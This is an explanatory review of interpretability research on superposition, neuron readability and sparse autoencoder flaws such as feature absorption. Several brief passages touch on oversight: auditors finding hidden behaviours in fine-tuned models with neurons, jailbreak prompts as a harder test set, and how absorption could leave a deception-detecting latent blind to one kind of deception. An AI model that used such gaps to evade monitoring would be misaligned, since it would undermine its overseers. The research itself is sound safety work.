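The evidence is stronger for the residual stream. GPT-2 small has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each with its own vector in a stream of 768 dimensions, so the vectors cannot all be perpendicular. Related tokens such as "cat" and "cats" may share features, but there would have to be over sixty times fewer features than tokens for the features to fit without overlap. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) examined open-weight language models and found strong superposition in them. Its theory predicts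 that the loss should fall in proportion to one over the width of the stream, and the models roughly followed this pattern. This is indirect support, since a different theory could predict the same curve.

The small transformer that Turner and colleagues trained provides more direct evidence. Its residual stream has 256 dimensions and its vocabulary has 4,096 tokens. When the model reads the token "IN", as in the capitalised word ACETYLCHOLINE, the strongest direct connection from that token to the output favours "utions" as the next token. In the training data "utions" never follows "IN", so whenever this connection affects the prediction, it makes the prediction worse. Training would not have favoured a large weight here if it could have set each connection separately. The connection is most likely an interference weight, a side effect of useful connections that share the same 256 dimensions.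 It does little damage because other parts of the model outweigh it.

### Linsefors's case against superposition in neurons

In late November 2026, four days after Shone and Dunlap published their defence of neurons, Linsefors, who helped work out the mathematics of computation in superposition, published *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*. Linsefors (2026) believes that something like superposition occurs in the residual stream of a typical transformer but mostly not among its MLP neurons. The claim covers well-trained networks at or near full capacity. A network with spare capacity doesn't have to compress anything. Linsefors gives four reasons for the conclusion and presents it as a current belief.

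The first is that superposition everywhere would cause too much noise. If a neuron reads one feature from a stream with d dimensions while k other features are active in random directions, the typical interference is about √(k/d) of a full-strength signal. For 50 active features and 768 dimensions, this is about a quarter, which a threshold can usually filter out. But if the neurons also held features in superposition, the block would add a second round of errors when it wrote back to the stream, and the next layer would start from a noisier signal. The construction by Linsefors and Bushnaq keeps such errors under control when each circuit uses few neurons, so noise limits how much superposition a network can use but does not rule it out. A network could use it only for its rarest features, which are seldom active together.

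The second reason is that the stream needs compression much more than the neurons do. In GPT-2 small, for example, the neurons of all twelve layers write to the same stream, which has one dimension for every 48 neurons. That explains why superposition would appear in the stream first, but it doesn't show whether a single layer must compute more concepts than it has neurons.

The third reason is that a network could correct the errors, but doing so is probably not worth the resources it would take. In theory, a network that computes in superposition should treat feature directions differently from other directions, because a small push along a feature direction could be a signal, while a push in a random direction is probably noise that it should suppress. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this prediction and reports that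 language models do show such correction. So networks seem to spend the resources at least sometimes. This finding does not refute Linsefors, because a network would also need to clean up noise that comes only from the crowded residual stream.

The last reason is that a method called VPD found fewer subcomponents in use in a language model's MLP blocks than there are neurons. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), including Linsefors, developed VPD to split a network's weights into subcomponents that each do part of the computation. If the blocks were computing more things than they have neurons, one would expect more subcomponents than neurons. This is the only one of the four reasons based on a measurement of a trained language model's MLP blocks, but the measurement depends on the tool. The count will be too low if VPD misses rare computations or merges several of them into one subcomponent,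 and these are the computations best suited to superposition.

Linsefors's conclusion seems more likely than not to hold for most of what neurons do, mainly because the strongest evidence for superposition comes from the residual stream. It is less certain for rare facts. A good test would be to train a network on a known number of unrelated facts, well above its number of neurons, and check whether each fact has its own neurons, shares neurons in the voting style, or is encoded some other way.

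### Recovering features from a compressed signal

If superposition is real, it is a feature of the model, and an accurate tool will detect it. An explanation of the model may still be possible. Engineers have long known that they can often reconstruct a signal from far fewer measurements than it has entries if most of the entries are zero. This method, called compressed sensing, searches for the sparsest signal that fits the measurements.

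A researcher may even be able to recover more features than the network can easily use, because the researcher can run a slow search, while the network reads its own stream with linear maps followed by simple nonlinear functions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes features that a network represents linearly from features that a linear map can also read out. With a search of the kind used in compressed sensing, the number of dimensions needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of features active at once. The paper proves that with a linear readout, it grows roughly with the square of that number. In both cases it grows only slowly with the total number of features, so a few thousand dimensions can hold a very large number of features if few are active together.

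Compressed sensing assumes that the directions are known, but researchers studying a language model also have to learn the directions from its activations, which they try to do with SAEs.

Sometimes the information about which features were active is lost. In the pentagon, two non-neighbouring features at full strength add up to an arrow of length 0.618 that points exactly along the feature between them. That middle feature, active alone at a strength of 0.618, would produce the same two numbers. No tool could tell the two cases apart from h, but neither could any later layer that receives only h, so an explanation of what the network does next would not need to distinguish them.

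## Are individual neurons as hard to interpret as was thought?

The view that single neurons are unreadable grew out of work on InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google researchers built in 2014. Its early layers contained neurons that detected recognisable features, such as curves, but its deeper layers looked chaotic. The best-known example was a neuron labelled 4e:55, which fired strongly for both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. In 2020 Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues described another example in *Zoom In*, where a signal for cars appeared to spread into a set of dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car signal there for later layers to recover, and called this superposition.

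The first large studies of language models were even more discouraging. Cammarata recalls two results from 2023. Bricken and colleagues rated neurons in their one-layer transformer on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. A project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

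The OpenAI project used automated neuron descriptions, which researchers still use to label neurons in bulk. A language model reads the passages on which a neuron fires most strongly and briefly describes what they have in common. A second model, given only the description, predicts the neuron's activation on each token of new text. The closer the predictions are to the real activations, the higher the description scores. A low score can mean that the neuron responds to unrelated things, but it can also mean that the first model wrote a poor description or that the second predicted poorly from a good one. The 1.7 per cent therefore depended partly on how well the language models of 2023 could do these two tasks.

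Much of the field moved on to sparse autoencoders and other methods that replace neurons with learned features. In October and November 2026, several researchers argued that the field had given up on neurons too early.

### The cat-and-car neuron reread

Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, withdrew his earlier reading of InceptionV1 in an essay on 15 October 2026. He partly blames the tools of the time for the mistake. To see what a neuron detects, researchers had a program adjust the pixels of an image step by step until the neuron fired as strongly as possible. The Chinese technology journalist 高 (2026) explains in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* that InceptionV1's training images included a great many cats and dogs, so the program could raise the activation by adding whiskers and fur, and researchers wrongly concluded that the neuron detected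 animals.

Cammarata's team constrained the program to produce images that activated the network as real photographs do. They also looked for the images that most suppressed each neuron. On this evidence, 4e:55 detects V shapes. It fires for the pointed face of a fox, flames, the nose of a car and the V-shaped jets of water from a fireboat, while round faces, balls and wheels suppress it. The supposed dog neurons turned out to detect objects that face the camera and look the same on both sides. Cars seen from the front also fit this description, so the car signal passes through these neurons to later ones that recognise cars.

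A person who looks hard enough can find a shape that almost any two objects share, so the new description of 4e:55 could be another plausible story. In its favour, nobody would have predicted the fireboat from "cats and cars", and the images that suppress the neuron also fit the new description. It would be more convincing if a separate measurement of how V-shaped an object is could predict the neuron's activation on photographs the researchers had chosen in advance.

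Cammarata also argues that if the network had stored the car signal in superposition among the dog neurons, some later neuron should read out that particular combination, and he reports that none does. He knows of no other published circuit of this kind. The field's original example of superposition is therefore much weaker evidence than it was, though the evidence from the residual streams of language models never depended on it.

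### Recursive generalization

Many neurons still respond to things that look different. Cammarata attributes most of these cases to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron that responds to one thing starts responding to a related thing during training, and then to something related to that. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". 高 describes a visual example in which a neuron that detects rapeseed flowers starts responding to yellow objects, round objects, dogs in flower fields and finally broccoli. A researcher who saw only the flowers and the broccoli would think the combination was arbitrary.

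Superposition groups features because they rarely occur together, so knowing one of a neuron's features doesn't help predict the rest, whereas under recursive generalization each feature should be linked to at least one of the others. Plausible links are weak evidence, because a chain of four or five steps can connect almost anything. Saved copies of the network from successive stages of training are better evidence, because they show whether the neuron spread in the order the links suggest. Cammarata says he has watched neurons grow this way and that the pattern holds everywhere he has looked.

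He also tested what happens when a network has too few neurons. According to 高, he cut one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. InceptionV1 has no residual stream, so the signal could not bypass the smaller layer. All ten neurons were interpretable, and each detected a wider range of features than before. For example, a single neuron for curves and rings replaced ten earlier detectors for curves at different angles.

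This experiment is weaker evidence against superposition than it looks. In Elhage and colleagues' toy model, superposition appeared only when features were rare, but curves occur in nearly every photograph, and curves at neighbouring angles are easy to merge. Superposition would be most likely with thousands of rare, unrelated facts, which a layer that detects curves does not represent.

The last layer of InceptionV1 had seemed the most hopeless part, because researchers could easily interpret almost none of its neurons. Cammarata retrained the network with later improvements in architecture but the same size and training data, and 99 to 100 per cent of the new version's last-layer neurons are easy to interpret. Small versions have one neuron for many kinds of car, which larger versions split into neurons for particular kinds.

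Better tools cannot fully explain the change, because the deep layers remain messy when Cammarata retrains the original architecture and examines it with the new tools. The old tools made matters look worse than they were, but the original design also had a defect, which later designs happened to fix. The last layer is also a favourable place to look for interpretable neurons, since it sits directly before the output, which assigns the input to one of 1,000 categories. Cammarata describes the rest of the retrained network as broadly legible too.

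### What the 90 per cent counts

The essay's most widely repeated figure comes from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Cammarata and his colleagues estimate that roughly 90 per cent of its neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and the researchers do not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent. They found similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters.

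A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. The simple neurons of older models output zero or a positive number, but most current models use gated neurons, which multiply two readings of the stream vector h:

activation = SiLU(g · h) × (u · h)

SiLU is a smooth function that stays close to zero for negative inputs and close to the input for large positive ones, so the first factor works as a gate. When the gate is open, the second factor determines the sign, so the neuron can add its output vector w to the residual stream or subtract it. The two signs, or poles, can have different roles. If 90 per cent of poles were clean and a neuron's two poles were independent, both would be clean in 81 per cent of neurons, but many of those neurons would still have two roles, one for each sign.

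The figure also depends on how weak an activation can be and still count. Cammarata describes a neuron for the *Titanic* whose weaker activations include other voyages and steam engines. Some activations looked unrelated until the researchers noticed that the neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". Their tool hadn't revealed this because it used only the preceding text. Some invented numbers show how three reasonable rules would count such a neuron's jobs. Suppose it fires on 2,000 tokens, with a maximum activation of 10. Its activation is above 8 on 100 tokens about the *Titanic*, between 4 and 8 on 400 tokens about other voyages, and below 4 on 1,500 tokens about steam engines or just before "boat".

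| Which activations count | Tokens | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest 5 per cent | 100 | The *Titanic* |
| Above 40 per cent of the highest value | 500 | The *Titanic* and other voyages |
| All | 2,000 | The *Titanic*, other voyages, steam engines and "boat" |

Even with the threshold fixed, researchers can disagree about whether the *Titanic* and other voyages are one thing or two. Cammarata mentions a similar case, closely related idioms in two languages. In small samples that he examined more closely, counting only strong activations, about 97 per cent of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. He puts little weight on any single score, and says he kept a rough number in the essay because early reviewers felt lost without one.

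The figures of 1.7 per cent and 90 per cent therefore come from different tests, and the rise between them does not measure progress on one scale. The OpenAI project tested how well descriptions predicted activations in an older model, while the Qwen audit checked whether each pole has one main function. The audit is reasonable evidence that arbitrary mixtures are uncommon among strong activations. Other studies have better evidence on whether short descriptions can predict what neurons do.

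### Circuits built from neurons

Before the essay appeared, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had tested whether circuits need learned features at all. They used sentences in which a language model has to choose a verb that agrees with its subject. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, it should prefer "does" to "do". The measure S is the score of the correct verb form minus the score of the wrong one. They selected neurons with 300 pairs of sentences, tested the resulting circuit on 40 others, and replaced every neuron outside the circuit with its average value. The faithfulness of the circuit is

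faithfulness = (S with only the circuit − S with no neurons) / (S with the full model − S with no neurons)

where "no neurons" means that all of them have their average values. A perfect circuit scores 1. The researchers also ran the reverse test, in which they averaged out the circuit and kept the rest.

In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests, and circuits made of SAE latents were no smaller. Arora and colleagues give two reasons why earlier comparisons favoured SAEs, one of which is that researchers had used the output of the whole MLP block as their baseline. The entries of that output, like those of the residual stream, have no special meaning. Circuits built from neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from these outputs.

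The other reason was the way researchers estimated each neuron's importance. Testing every neuron by ablation would take too long, so they multiply the change in a neuron's activation between two sentences by the gradient, which is the rate at which S responds to that neuron:

importance ≈ change in activation × gradient of S

The gradient can be noisy in a deep network. The usual remedy, integrated gradients, averages it over several steps between the two sentences. Arora and colleagues instead used RelP, which computes the gradient once, in a copy of the network where linear approximations replace the nonlinear functions. This closed the remaining gap with SAEs. They ran the final tests on the original network, so the approximation affected only the choice of neurons. Since the network had not changed, the apparent need for large circuits of neurons came from the tools.

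The researchers also traced how a version of the model answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found 257 important neurons and picked out 23 with particularly meaningful automated descriptions, which they sorted into six groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". They then multiplied the activations in each group by a chosen number, which changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. When they suppressed the Texas group, for example, the model named the capital of a different state. Changing the strength of a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of the capital in most of a set of 50 such questions.

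These interventions are good evidence that the groups do what their names suggest. But they do not explain the other 234 neurons, and the researchers chose the 23 because their descriptions made sense. Circuits are much harder to interpret when they include connections as well as neurons. Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to reach 80 per cent faithfulness on verb agreement when they selected both. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

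### Predicting a neuron from its description

Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, published the technical companion to his essay in November 2026. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Its MLP blocks consist of many small sub-blocks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. They found that the model loses little when they switch off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in the chosen experts.

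They defined a neuron's role by its place in the computation. For each strong activation, they traced which earlier neurons caused it and which later neurons used it, then grouped activations with similar causes and effects into modes. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. For instance, one neuron's main mode was for Colorado, but it also had a rare mode for tornadoes. This approach doesn't depend on whether two texts look similar to a human reader, but someone still has to decide how similar two traces must be to count as one mode. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

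AI agents then ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a description of it, which the researchers tested in several ways. In one test, a judge model that saw only the description could tell passages on which the neuron fires from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This test is fairly easy. If a neuron fires on Colorado, for example, random text will seldom mention what it responds to, so the description "American states" might do almost as well as the correct one. The mistake would show up only on passages about other states, such as Utah or Kansas.

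High accuracy can also be less useful than it sounds when a neuron fires rarely. If it fires on one passage in 1,000 and the judge wrongly accepts 5 per cent of the others, a search through 1,000 passages would produce about 50 false alarms and one correct match.

The simulation test is more demanding. The researchers switched off a neuron, which made the model's predictions worse, and then gave the neuron the values that the judge predicted from the description. For strong activations, this repaired 73 per cent of the damage that could be repaired. The judge also used descriptions to write new texts that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This is the most impressive result, because a description that merely summarised familiar examples would be unlikely to lead to a stronger one.

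Neurons had most of their influence when their activation was above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, and the stronger an activation was, the more precisely the researchers could describe it. An account of strong activations therefore covers most of a neuron's effect, but it leaves out many weak activations, whose combined effect on an unusual input might matter.

### What neurons write

What a neuron writes is a much simpler question than what makes it fire, because its output vector w is fixed. Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens to translate w into words, and published their work on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog two weeks after Tigges and colleagues published theirs.

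The J-lens comes from Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, who built it to find the concepts that a model is ready to put into words. Elie, in *J-space, open models*, an account written mostly by an AI model, describes the calculation. The averaged Jacobian for layer ℓ is a matrix J, which gives the typical effect on the final layer of a small push to the residual stream at layer ℓ. The network's own output matrix U turns the final stream into a score for every token, so for a vector v at layer ℓ

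word scores = U J v

The readout is the set of highest-scoring words. To read a neuron, one replaces v with w. Without J, the calculation would treat the vector as if it were already at the final layer and ignore what the layers in between do to it.

Their neuron for "John", in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B, shows what an input-based description can miss. The automated description of when it fires does not mention John, so a researcher who read only that description would have misclassified the neuron. The gate is open only when the activation is negative, so in practice the neuron subtracts w, which raises the score of "John".

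Shone and Dunlap also tested the objection that the meaning of a vector changes from layer to layer. They moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning in most layers. The many neurons involved in recalling a fact generally represented concepts related to it, so a fact can be spread across many neurons and still be readable.

Their method makes neurons look simple partly by construction, since each has only one output vector. The more informative finding is that this vector rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once, which we would expect more often if neurons were in superposition. The J-lens expresses every effect as a list of words, so it may miss effects that have no verbal form. J is also an average, so a neuron may act differently in a particular context. Even a clear output doesn't explain why a neuron fires on one text and not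 another.

Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons on practical safety tasks in a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They worked about as well as trained methods for steering a model's behaviour. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received further training. These results matter because neurons are already part of the network and need no extra training or labels. If neurons were arbitrary mixtures, it would be hard to choose useful ones from their descriptions and readouts.

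### Larger models use more neurons

Tigges and colleagues based the first of their claims on a single model. A reply at the end of November, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), tested that claim on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons each model must keep on each token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9 per cent, the rise that Tigges and colleagues had reported.

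In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed on each token fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose about twentyfold. Three other families of dense models, which have no separate experts, showed the same pattern.

| Family | Sizes compared | Growth in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Growth in neurons needed |
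|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 100-fold | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 23-fold | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 7-fold | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 4-fold | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

These numbers give both sides some support. Larger models use a smaller share of their neurons for a prediction, but the number of neurons to follow is still higher. In every family that number grew more slowly than the number of parameters, which is mildly encouraging for explaining very large models. The fixed budget also exaggerates the growth somewhat, because larger models start with a lower loss, so 2.9 per cent of it allows them a smaller absolute error.

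The study also indicates that the model, though still sparse, is less sparse than the original figure implied. Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or about 7.8 per cent, but they also kept all of a shared expert that is active on every token. Including the shared expert, their rule keeps about 18 per cent of active neurons. Ranking all the active neurons together lowers the necessary share to 12 per cent.

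Some of the apparent selectivity of neurons in mixture-of-experts models may come from the router. The router sends each expert only certain tokens, so a neuron in that expert can look specialised without being very selective itself. When inneratom-ai sorted the tokens in two such models with a standard clustering method instead, the neurons looked almost as selective. This structure is real, because the router is part of the network, but a description of the neuron alone would attribute the router's effect to the neuron. The check did not include the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, where routing depends much less on the token's identity.

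Despite its title, the reply is only about how many neurons matter. A network could need 286,000 neurons for each token even if each neuron had only one job. inneratom-ai next plans to study Cammarata's 90 per cent figure, using new labels for neurons.

### Which texts the researchers used

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, objects that the results depend on which texts the researchers fed to the model. People want to interpret models largely in order to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations that nobody has tested, and a neuron that looks simple on ordinary text may behave differently there. The post suggests several harder cases: patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself, random strings of words, rare tokens that provoke strange behaviour, system prompts, and prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.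 It also proposes a simple standard, which is that an explanation should tell us more about the model's behaviour than we could learn by reading the prompt.

This is a serious objection, and earlier research supports it. Shone and Dunlap cite a 2021 finding that explanations of neurons change with the dataset. A smaller sample could easily have missed the Colorado neuron's rare tornado mode, for example. The texts that the judge model wrote for Tigges and colleagues do go beyond the corpus, but they test whether a description is right about what it includes, so they cannot reveal a function that it omits. A fair test would finalize the descriptions first and then measure how well they predict activations on the kinds of text that testingthewaters lists.

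### The critics and the commercial interest

Several researchers thought the essay claimed too much. MIT Technology Review collected their reactions in October, and *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises its article. Christopher Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of top models, and thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the state of interpretability. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026), Nanda also thinks that Cammarata applies the word "readable" too broadly.

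These reactions came before the November papers, and Potts's description of the essay as a hunch fit the evidence then better than it does now. The simulation and steering results are measurements that others can try to repeat. Hilton's point still holds that a researcher can label 90 per cent of a model's neurons and understand only a tiny fraction of how it works, because the two proportions measure different things. Cammarata told the magazine that some readers had taken his claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter was still an open question.

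Goodfire also has a financial interest in the outcome, since it sells interpretability tools. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks about acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. This is a reason to give more weight to evidence from elsewhere. Arora and colleagues work at Transluce and Stanford, and Shone and Dunlap did their research at Anthropic. Their results support the view that neurons are useful and mostly readable units, but neither group repeated the Qwen audit, so Goodfire is still the only source for the 90 per cent figure.

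### Readable parts and an understood whole

The largest Gemma 3 model needs 286,000 neurons for one token. Describing each one accurately in ten words would take almost three million words, and would still leave out the attention heads, which determine what information reaches each position. The circuits for verb agreement are much smaller because they explain only one choice between two verb forms, with attention running as usual and every other neuron held at its average.

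Readable neurons can also combine into something that none of them represents alone. In the circuit for the question about Dallas, the group that Arora and colleagues call "Dallas" contains one neuron that responds mainly to Houston and another that responds to various places in Texas. One neuron in the "say Austin" group has a description about words ending in "un". Each description may be accurate, but a reader who had only the descriptions would not guess that these neurons help a model get from Dallas to Austin.

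Tigges and colleagues simulated neurons one at a time, leaving the rest of the network intact. A much harder test would replace all the neurons at once with values predicted from their descriptions. Small errors in each layer would then feed into the next, and the model's loss would measure how much of the computation the descriptions had captured.

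## What do sparse autoencoders miss, and why?

The case for neurons drew interest in 2026 partly because sparse autoencoders (SAEs) had disappointed many of their users. SAEs can fail in several ways, most of which result from how researchers train them. At least one may also be partly due to the network itself.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a network with a single hidden layer, and it processes one activation vector x at a time. Its first half, the encoder, computes a strength for every latent:

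fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

The vector eᵢ determines what latent i responds to, and because of the ReLU a latent is either off or positive. The second half, the decoder, adds up the dictionary's directions dᵢ in proportion to these strengths, plus a constant vector c:

x̂ = c + Σ fᵢ dᵢ

Training adjusts all of these numbers to reduce the average of the loss

L = |x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ |dᵢ|

over a very large number of activations. The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, which charges for each active latent in proportion to its strength, and λ sets how heavily it counts. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used this form of the loss. The factor |dᵢ|, the length of the direction, closes a loophole. Without it, training could halve every strength and double the length of every direction, which would halve the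 penalty and leave the reconstruction unchanged. Other designs fix the length of every direction at 1. TopK SAEs have no penalty and simply keep the k strongest latents on each input.

The sparsity penalty favours a reconstruction that uses few latents, as in compressed sensing. This reconstruction may be the correct one if few of the network's features are active at once. But the loss does not depend on what the network does with the activation afterwards, so an SAE can reach a low loss with latents that the network does not use.

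Early results were encouraging. In 2023 Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on their one-layer model, and found that more training data made the latents sharper and easier to interpret. In 2024 Templeton and colleagues applied SAEs to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. One latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and images, although they had trained the SAE only on text. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and together they explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations.

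The largest SAE had about 34 million latents, but 65 per cent of them never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left roughly 12 million in use. For the four latents the team examined most closely, strong activations nearly always matched the description. The team had more trouble measuring whether a latent fires on all the text its description covers.

### Splitting and missing features

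When researchers train a larger dictionary on the same activations, one latent often splits into several narrower ones, a pattern called feature splitting. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) cites a latent from the 2023 study that responded to base64, a way of writing binary data as text. In a larger SAE, it became three latents, for letters, digits and encoded text. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports separate latents for words that begin with a small "l" and a capital "L".

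Chanin and colleagues consider such splits fairly harmless, because a researcher can easily find both latents and treat them as one. Splitting reveals little about the network, because a network can represent both a general concept and its special cases, and the researcher's choice of dictionary size determines which of them get a latent.

Leask and colleagues asked whether larger SAEs only divide the same features more finely. They inserted latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one, a technique they call stitching. If the reconstruction improves, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it gets worse, the smaller SAE already had that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice.

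One study compared eight SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents. Of the 1,536 latents in the second smallest SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure". When it was active, the smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher than usual, while the larger one's rose by only 0.29. Small SAEs therefore miss some features altogether. Adding latents reduces this problem, so it is a limit of the tool, but it makes another problem worse.

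### Absorption

Suppose a network represents "starts with S" and the word "short" with perpendicular unit vectors a and b, respectively. Since "short" starts with S, b never occurs without a. The activation is a + b on the word "short" and a on other words that start with S.

The obvious dictionary has one latent for a and one for b. On "short" both fire at strength 1, so the penalty is 2λ. But an SAE can replace the latent for b with a merged latent in the direction (a + b)/√2. Since a + b has length √2, the merged latent can reconstruct it exactly by firing alone at strength √2, which lowers the penalty to about 1.41λ.

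| Input | Separate latents | Penalty | With a merged latent | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another S-word (a) | a at 1 | 1λ | a at 1 | 1λ |
| "short" (a + b) | a at 1, b at 1 | 2λ | merged latent at 1.41 | 1.41λ |

The latent for a has to stay off on "short", and it does if the encoder uses the direction a − b, whose dot product is 1 with a but 1 − 1 = 0 with a + b. The latent then seems to mean "starts with S" but does not activate on "short". Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption, because the more specific latent has absorbed part of the general feature.

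If a occurs on 25 per cent of inputs and b on 5 per cent, the merged solution lowers the average penalty from 0.30λ to 0.27λ. More training data would not help, because the merged solution has the lower loss. The network in this example has two features with perpendicular directions and no superposition, so the fault lies entirely in the SAE's training objective.

Chanin and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on artificial activations with four features in 50 dimensions. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four. When feature b occurred only together with feature a, the SAE learned a merged latent for the two, and the latent for a stopped firing when b was present. This is called absorption. Their proof that absorption lowers the sparsity penalty assumes that lengthening the merged direction adds nothing to the penalty, which therefore falls from 2 to 1 when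 both features occur. TopK SAEs, which limit the number of active latents to k, showed absorption too, since a merged latent frees one of the k places. Absorption also occurred in part when b sometimes appeared alone. When b occurred without feature a 5 per cent of the time, the latent for a still fired on inputs with both features, but at 0.67 instead of 1.

The same thing happens in language models. Chanin and colleagues trained linear probes to read the first letter of a word from the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and compared them with SAE latents. One latent in layer 3 looked like a good detector for words starting with S, but it didn't fire on "short". A latent for that word fired instead. The "short" latent pointed only slightly in the probe's direction, about a fifth as much as the main latent did, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed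 a similar amount in that direction.

Ablating the "short" latent damaged the model's ability to name the first letter far more than ablating any other latent. The effect disappeared once the researchers removed the probe's direction from the "short" latent. This is strong evidence that the network used one direction for S-words, including "short", and that the SAE split that direction across latents.

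Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones. Absorption was more common in wider and sparser SAEs, and no SAE matched the probes at recognising first letters. These gaps matter most to anyone monitoring a model. A latent that seems to detect deception could stay off for one kind of deception that has its own latent, and the examples that activate the first latent most strongly would not reveal the gap.

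### Latents made of smaller parts

The sparsity penalty can favour merged latents even when features are independent. Leask and colleagues describe a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents, one for each colour and shape, uses two of them to represent a blue square. Giving each of the nine combinations its own latent reduces this to one and, if the colour and shape directions are perpendicular, again lowers the penalty from 2λ to 1.41λ. A large SAE has room for all nine combinations, although the network has only six features.

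To look for such combinations in a real SAE, they trained a second SAE on the 49,152 directions in the dictionary of an SAE for GPT-2 small. The second SAE represented each direction as a combination of about four of its own 2,304 latents. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, German matters, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance. The parts also resembled the latents of a small SAE trained directly on GPT-2.

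The result shows that many latents are not basic, but it is less clear what the basic units are, or whether any exist. The second SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, so the parts give an incomplete account of "Einstein". Some parts are also odd, such as the latent for Californian cities that appeared among the parts of the Android operating system latent. The second SAE also has a sparsity limit, so its latents could be combinations too.

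The network may also be partly responsible. It could have a distinct feature for Einstein whose direction is close to those of other scientists, because later layers should treat these people similarly. Then "Einstein" would be both a unit and a combination. Leask and colleagues are uncertain whether basic units exist and advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and use the one that suits the task.

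### Different dictionaries from different starts

Paulo and Belrose found that their SAEs for Llama 3 8B shared only 30 per cent of their latents, but their test was strict. They matched the latents of two SAEs one-to-one to maximise total similarity, and counted a pair as shared only if its encoder vectors and its dictionary directions both had a similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical. By this test, two SAEs with 32,768 latents each, trained on a smaller model, Pythia 160M, shared 42 per cent. Even across nine such SAEs, about 35 per cent of the latents in any one appeared in none of the others. Many of these had clear descriptions, so a single SAE misses interpretable latents that another run would have found.

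Longer training increased the overlap and larger dictionaries reduced it. The type of SAE also affected it. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several types on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5 per cent.

| Type of SAE | Average number of active latents | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
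|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
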